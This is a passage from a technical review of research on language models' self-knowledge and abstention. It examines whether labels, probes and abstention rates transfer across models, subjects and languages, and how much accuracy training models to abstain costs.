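| Question text alone | Train a classifier on the words or on a sentence encoder's output | Topic, format and wording |
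| Popularity | Count page views, and articles that mention both subject and answer | General obscurity |
| Another model | Train it, or a probe on its activations, to predict the target's results | Any sense of difficulty that a capable reader could have |

Comparing a classifier with a constant guess matters mainly when the score is accuracy, because a constant guess always has an AUROC of 0.5. Llama 3 8B was wrong about 80% of the time on one of Seo and colleagues' question sets, so predicting failure every time would be about 80% accurate. The question-only classifier was hardly better, at 82%.

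Aijaz and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.95, but it is unclear how much of the prediction is specific to the model. The models they tested shared most of their unknown facts, so a probe trained on another model's activations might have scored nearly as high, but they did not train one.

Comparison with a weak model would make almost any target seem to have privileged knowledge, so at least one of the other models should be more capable than the target. It also helps to have each model predict the other, as Kadavath and colleagues did, because a model that is simply a better predictor will then be more accurate about both models.

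## Whether labels and scores carry over to other models, domains and languages

Labelling questions by repeated sampling takes a lot of computing time, so evaluators have good reason to reuse existing labels. They may also want to apply a detector, such as a probe or a model trained to predict P(IK), to questions unlike those it was trained on, or use a model's score on one test to predict its scores on others. One kind of reuse may work when another doesn't. For example, two models may fail on mostly the same questions even though a probe trained on one subject is useless on another.

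### How far two models' labels overlap

Jaccard similarity measures how much two sets overlap. It is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose one model doesn't know the answers to 80 questions, another doesn't know the answers to 70, and 60 questions are in both sets. The two sets contain 90 different questions, so their similarity is 60/90, or about 0.67.

Aijaz and colleagues calculated this for the facts about Arab culture that they had labelled for five models. The first row of the table covers the nine pairs of models from different families. The last row compares two labellings of Gemma-4-12B based on separate samples, which shows how much overlap is possible given sampling noise.

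| | Unknown facts | Known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between models from different families | 0.75–0.91 | 0.16–0.61 |
| Ratio to the similarity expected by chance (Arabic) | 1.1–1.6 | 5–12 |
| Similarity between two labellings of one model | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The unknown sets overlap so much partly because they are so large. If two models fail on shares p and q of the questions and their failures are unrelated, the expected similarity is about pq/(p + q − pq). For two models that each fail on 90%, that is 0.81/0.99, or 0.82. For the 10% that each knows, it is 0.01/0.19, or 0.05. A similarity of 0.82 between unknown sets could be coincidence, while 0.3 between known sets would be strong evidence that the models had learned many of the same facts. Relative to chance, the models overlap more in what they know than in what they don't, although the raw figures fit the paper's title, *Ignorance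 Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*.

The raw overlap matters more for reusing labels. If two models know equally many facts, a similarity of J means that each knows 2J/(1 + J) of the facts the other knows. The range for known facts therefore means that each model knows between 28% and 76% of the facts the other knows, compared with an overlap of 93% between two labellings of the same model. An evaluator who borrowed another model's "known" labels would include many questions that the new model can't reliably answer.

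Borrowed "unknown" labels are more accurate. Depending on the pair and the language, 76–99% of the facts unknown to one model were also unknown to a model from another family. Labelling every fact "unknown" would be right most of the time, but the borrowed labels were right 4 to 22 percentage points more often. The gain was largest between gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.6-35B, which both reasoned before answering.

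Labels borrowed from another model would be less precise in a balanced test. Suppose a model doesn't know 70% of the facts, and another model's labels flag 95% of those with 80% precision, which is within the ranges Aijaz and colleagues observed. The labels must then flag about 55% of the facts the model does know. In a test with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, only about 63% of the flags would be correct.

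Within one family, a larger model's "unknown" labels can be reliable for a smaller model. Of the facts that Gemma-4-31B didn't know, Gemma-4-12B didn't know 98% either. But the larger model knew nearly twice as many facts, so the smaller model's "unknown" labels would be less reliable for the larger one.

Changing a model's settings can change its labels as much as switching to another model. When Aijaz and colleagues turned on reasoning in Gemma-4-12B, the set of Arabic questions labelled unknown had a similarity of 0.85 to the set from when reasoning was off. This is well below the 0.98 for repeated labelling and within the range for models from different families. An evaluator who plans to test a model with reasoning on should therefore label the questions with reasoning on.

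### Common facts and leading models

These results come from testing open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on obscure facts. Aijaz and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other domains or to proprietary models.

On common facts, the pattern could reverse. If two models each know a random 90% of the questions, the expected similarity is 0.82 between their sets of known questions and 0.05 between their sets of unknown ones. "Known" labels would then be safer to reuse for another model than "unknown" labels.

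Leading models may also know many facts that smaller models don't, which limits how accurate a smaller model's "unknown" labels can be for a leading model. Suppose a small model doesn't know the answers to 80% of the questions in a test, and a leading model doesn't know the answers to 20%. Even if the small model also doesn't know any of the answers in that 20%, only a quarter of its "unknown" labels will be right for the leading model.

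A shared answer key could also exaggerate how much ignorance models have in common. If the key omits a correct name for the answer, the fact can look unknown to every model that uses that name. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

### Predicting success on other kinds of task

Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict P(IK) on TriviaQA alone, then tested it on four other tasks, including LAMBADA, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. They trained a second version on all the tasks except GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

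| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |

The version trained on trivia did better than chance on every task, but much worse on three tasks than on trivia. Its AUROC was higher on arithmetic than on trivia, perhaps because long sums look hard. If so, the arithmetic result may reflect an ability to recognize hard questions more than self-knowledge.

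Broader training helped on every task, but only the GSM8K row shows whether it helps on an unfamiliar one, because the second version had been trained on the others. AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752, so training on varied tasks does seem to help with a new one. Larger models also generalized better from trivia to arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA.

The probabilities carried over less well than the ranking. On arithmetic, the version trained on trivia ranked problems very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the version whose training included arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%.

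More varied training did not fully solve this problem. On GSM8K, the version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, while the version with more varied training was overconfident. The better Brier score on GSM8K is also less impressive than it looks, because the model got most of the problems wrong and could score well by giving every problem a low probability.

Detectors can also lose accuracy on new subject areas within factual recall, as Seo and colleagues' probe did. Lu's conflict cases suggest that even a probe that carries over may be tracking the model's judgement instead of correctness.

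Aijaz and colleagues trained their probes on Arabic and English questions together, so their high AUROCs don't show whether a probe trained only on English would work in Arabic. They do cite a 2025 study by Chenghao Xiao and others as evidence that such probes transfer across languages.

### Different kinds of unanswerable question

Detecting unanswerable questions is a different task from detecting gaps in a model's knowledge, but it raises the same problem of transfer. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on each of six datasets and tested them, unchanged, on the others. Two datasets contain mathematics problems with missing information (SUM and UMWP), two contain questions that the accompanying passage may not answer (SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue), and two contain questions that nobody can answer (SelfAware and KUQ).

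When a probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, its AUROC averaged between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model. The table gives the range across six models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, when the probe was trained on one dataset and tested on another.

| Training and test datasets | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SUM and UMWP, in both directions | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, in both directions | 0.77–0.90 |
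| Mathematics and SQuAD 2.0, in both directions | 0.38–0.94 |
| Mathematics and MuSiQue, in both directions | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

The probes carried over well between datasets of the same kind. Between mathematics and passages, how well they carried over depended on the model and the layer probed. Choosing the layer using only four of the datasets raised the lowest AUROC between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 from 0.38 to 0.66.

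Probes trained on SelfAware were close to chance on SUM. Models may represent "nobody knows" differently from "information is missing". Alternatively, because the wording of SelfAware's questions predicts their labels, the probes could have learned to recognize a style of question that doesn't occur in mathematics. To test this, Kamiński and colleagues repeated the experiment after removing the part of each activation that the wording could predict.

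| Model | SelfAware to SUM, original | SelfAware to SUM, wording removed | SelfAware and KUQ, wording removed | SelfAware to both mathematics sets, wording removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
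| Granite-4.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Removing the effect of wording improved transfer to SUM in all six models. In the two Gemma models, the probes then did better on SUM's mathematics questions than on KUQ, although KUQ contains the same kind of question as SelfAware. In three other models, the probes did almost equally well on both. Only Granite still showed a large difference. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether models represent the two kinds of question separately.

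This result also matters for known and unknown facts, because a probe that fails on a new dataset may have learned cues specific to its training questions and missed a general signal of the model's own ignorance.

### When the threshold fails

Using a detector to decide when a model should abstain requires setting a threshold. Kamiński and colleagues tested this with four models and four of the datasets. For each kind of question, they trained a probe and calibrated its probabilities on the other kinds. The model abstained whenever the probe gave a question more than a 50% probability of being unanswerable.

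This rule made Qwen3.5-9B and Granite-4.1-8B, the two models examined in detail, abstain on 94–99% of the mathematics problems and on none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Half the mathematics problems were answerable, so the models must have declined at least 88% of those. Although the threshold did not carry over, the ranking partly did, since within single datasets the probes still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones better than chance in seven of eight cases.

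In all four models, the probe increased the share of questions handled correctly by 15 to 21 percentage points compared with no intervention. A one-line instruction to abstain when appropriate increased it by 5 to 9 points more than the probe did. An evaluator with a small labelled sample from the new domain could instead use that sample to set the threshold.

A change of format can be harder to overcome. The team also tested the probes on 423 conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task one message at a time. In three of the four models, the probes' AUROC was only 0.20 to 0.55 at the middle and late layers, where they work best on single questions. New probes trained on conversations reached about 0.93, but a classifier based on the words in the user's messages reached 0.91, so the new probes may not have detected anything beyond the text of the conversation.

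### The same model in two languages

The effect of language on how often a model expresses doubt varies greatly between models. The table gives the rates Aijaz and colleagues found for all five models, where each rate is the share of unknown facts for which at least one of the eight replies expressed doubt.

| Model | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
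| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |

The English rates would predict the Arabic ones poorly. Llama-3.1-8B's Arabic rate is ten times its English rate. Aijaz and colleagues conclude that abstention is not a stable property of a model. But the models rank in the same order in both languages, except that Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-120B swap places. This suggests that some models generally abstain more than others, although five models are too few to be sure.

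Counting a question as doubted when even one of eight replies expresses doubt makes doubt look more common than it would to a user who asks once. Gemma-4-12B abstained in only 1.1% of individual replies to Arabic questions. Qwen3.6-35B's rates may also be too high, because about a fifth of its samples ran out of tokens before the model finished reasoning. The grading program treated this unfinished reasoning as an answer, so it may have counted passing doubts as abstentions.

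A test that mixes languages can hide these differences. If half the unknown questions were in Arabic and half in English, Llama-3.1-8B's combined rate would be about 28%, which doesn't reflect its rate in either language.

### Rankings in different subjects

Models' rankings also change from one subject to another. In the original AA-Omniscience results, Jackson and colleagues found different leaders by net score in different domains:

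- Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences.
- GPT-5.1 led in business.
- Grok 4 led in health, and in science, engineering and mathematics.

Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. Newer models have since replaced all of these at the top of the overall ranking.

Net scores combine knowledge with caution, so differences between domains don't show that a model's self-knowledge varies by subject. Grok 4 may simply know more about health than the other two leaders. Some changes in which model ranks first could also be due to chance. With 1,000 questions in a domain, a net score can have a standard error of about 3 points, while the best overall score was 4.8 and three models scored above zero. To compare self-knowledge across subjects, an evaluator would need to calculate AUROC or d′ separately for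 each subject.

### One model on several tests

The type of question can matter even more than the subject. For example, several research teams have tested Llama-3.1-8B. *PHANTOMBENCH* uses questions about invented concepts, while *KGHaluBench* (2026) uses questions about real entities. *Abstain-R1* reports how often the model declined unanswerable questions from three sets: SelfAware, the multiple-choice set Abstain-QA, and Abstain-Test, which draws mainly on AbstentionBench.

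| Source | Questions | Llama-3.1-8B's abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and Gonen | Invented concepts | 92.7% |
| *Abstain-R1* | SelfAware, unanswerable | 49.8% |
| *Abstain-R1* | Abstain-Test, unanswerable | 33.8% |
| *KGHaluBench* | Real entities | 31.2% |
| *Abstain-R1* | Abstain-QA, unanswerable | 10.3% |
| Aijaz and colleagues | Real facts unknown to the model, in English | 5.0% |

(The first rate is 100% minus the hallucination rate. The fourth is what remains after subtracting matching and hallucinated descriptions. The last counts a fact if any of eight replies expressed doubt.)

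The questions don't account for the whole range, because the prompts differ too. Aijaz and colleagues told models only to answer concisely, which encourages abstention less. Still, a reader would judge Llama-3.1-8B excellent at recognizing what it doesn't know from the first row alone, and poor at it from the last. It had the lowest hallucination rate of six models on invented concepts, but of the six unmodified models that *Abstain-R1* tested on SelfAware, it declined the fewest unanswerable questions.

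On *KGHaluBench*, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described the entity correctly 38.8% of the time. Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0%, while Gemma's was 58.7%, because Gemma abstained on only about 2.5% of questions. That difference in abstention may not carry over to a test with a different prompt.

### Rankings across tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have correlated models' rankings across a range of abstention benchmarks. The closest is *SSP-Bench* (2026), which compared the rankings of 20 models on fixed hallucination tests and on newly generated ones. The two rankings put 77.9% of the 190 pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The top four models kept their places, but models moved by an average of 3.5 places, compared with 6.65 expected by chance, and one moved by nine.

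The agreement is fairly good, but it mostly concerns accuracy. The models abstained on only 2.3% of questions on average, and ranking them by accuracy on attempted questions gave almost the same order as ranking them by how rarely they hallucinated. *SSP-Bench* therefore provides little evidence about whether a ranking by self-knowledge would carry over.

The table directly compares the six unmodified models in *Abstain-R1* by the share of unanswerable questions each declined.

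| Model | Abstain-Test | Abstain-QA | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4% | 31.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.9% | 34.7% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 9.1% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 35.5% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | 10.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.4% | 30.0% | 82.3% |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. It is 0.26 for Abstain-Test and Abstain-QA, 0.20 for Abstain-QA and SelfAware, and −0.09 for Abstain-Test and SelfAware. Qwen2.5-3B comes last on Abstain-Test and first on SelfAware, and without it the correlation between those two sets rises to 0.60. Six models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the table offers little support for treating a ranking on one of these sets as a general ranking of abstention.

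Kirichenko and colleagues found that the correlation between models' accuracy and their abstention on unanswerable questions varied substantially even among datasets within a single benchmark, AbstentionBench. An average over all 20 datasets can therefore hide these differences.

### Teaching a model to abstain

If training teaches a model to recognize its limits, the improvement should appear on tests it wasn't trained on. Training that only makes the model more cautious will also make it decline more questions it should answer.

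*Abstain-R1* describes a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained on answerable and unanswerable questions. In the main stage of training, for an answerable question, the model earned 1 point for a right answer and lost 1 for saying "I don't know". For an unanswerable question, it earned 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining the problem.

The table shows how often the model abstained before and after training. The d′ value, calculated from the abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions, measures how well the model's abstentions separate the two.

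| Test | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9.4% → 68.1% | 18.8% → 20.4% | −0.43 → 1.30 |
| Abstain-QA | 30.0% → 40.1% | 15.3% → 16.8% | 0.50 → 0.71 |
| SelfAware | 82.3% → 91.4% | Not reported | – |

Most of the improvement is on Abstain-Test, whose questions come from the same collections as the training questions. On Abstain-QA, which was not used in training, the improvement is smaller but real, because abstention rose much more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. On SelfAware, the improvement could be due entirely to the model abstaining more often overall. It could also come partly from the wording of the questions if the training questions included KUQ, which is part of AbstentionBench.

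Some of the gain doesn't require training. When the researchers put five worked examples in the original model's prompt, one of them unanswerable, it abstained on 59.2% of Abstain-Test's unanswerable questions and 23.2% of the answerable ones. That gives a d′ of 0.97, more than halfway from the original model's score to the trained model's.

### The cost in correct answers

The trained model answered 57.2% of Abstain-Test's answerable questions correctly. A version trained without the unanswerable questions answered 67.5% correctly and abstained on only 0.5%. By this comparison, learning to abstain lowered the share of correct answers by 10.3 percentage points. The original model answered 48.8% correctly, but it is a less fair comparison because the trained model had also practised answering questions.

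Those lost answers also suggest how well the model chose which questions to decline. It abstained on answerable questions 19.9 percentage points more often than the version trained without unanswerable questions. If abstention explains the whole loss, about 52% of the extra abstentions replaced a correct answer. The model was correct on 71.9% of the answerable questions it attempted, so it tended to decline harder ones, but it also declined many it could have answered correctly.

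The size of the penalty for declining answerable questions affects this trade-off. Without the penalty, the model abstained on 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also on 36.2% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on the answerable questions fell to 46.1%. A test that counted only abstentions on unanswerable questions would have ranked this version above the one with the penalty.

Arora and colleagues found that training a model to abstain using only mathematics problems can also change how it abstains in other subjects. They trained Qwen3-4B with five instructions that asked for different degrees of caution, and rewarded abstention more under the more cautious ones. They tested it on 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, which cover topics including history, medicine and moral dilemmas. The average F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 with a mildly optimistic instruction to 0.677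 with the most cautious one. An ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 0.590.

The model had clearly learned to follow the instructions outside mathematics, but F1 doesn't show how selectively it abstained. About 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that abstained on everything would have a precision of 0.447 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.618. The best score is only a little above that, though the comparison is approximate because the reported scores are averages over datasets with different shares of unanswerable questions. The researchers did not report how many answerable AbstentionBench questions the model still got right, so it is unclear how many correct answers it lost in other subjects.

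The estimate is clearer for mathematics. On the AIME competition problems, the most cautious instruction reduced right answers by 3.1 percentage points compared with the least cautious one. Under the least cautious instruction, 79.1% of answers were wrong, so at most 20.9% were right, and the model therefore lost at least about 15% of its right answers. A user who wants to avoid errors may accept that loss, but it is larger than the 3.1-point figure suggests.

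Yang and colleagues trained Llama models on trivia and tested them on questions about who wrote new papers. Their experiment is closer to a test of factual self-knowledge, but its known and unknown questions covered different subjects. None of these three experiments tested whether abstention learned in one language carries over to another.
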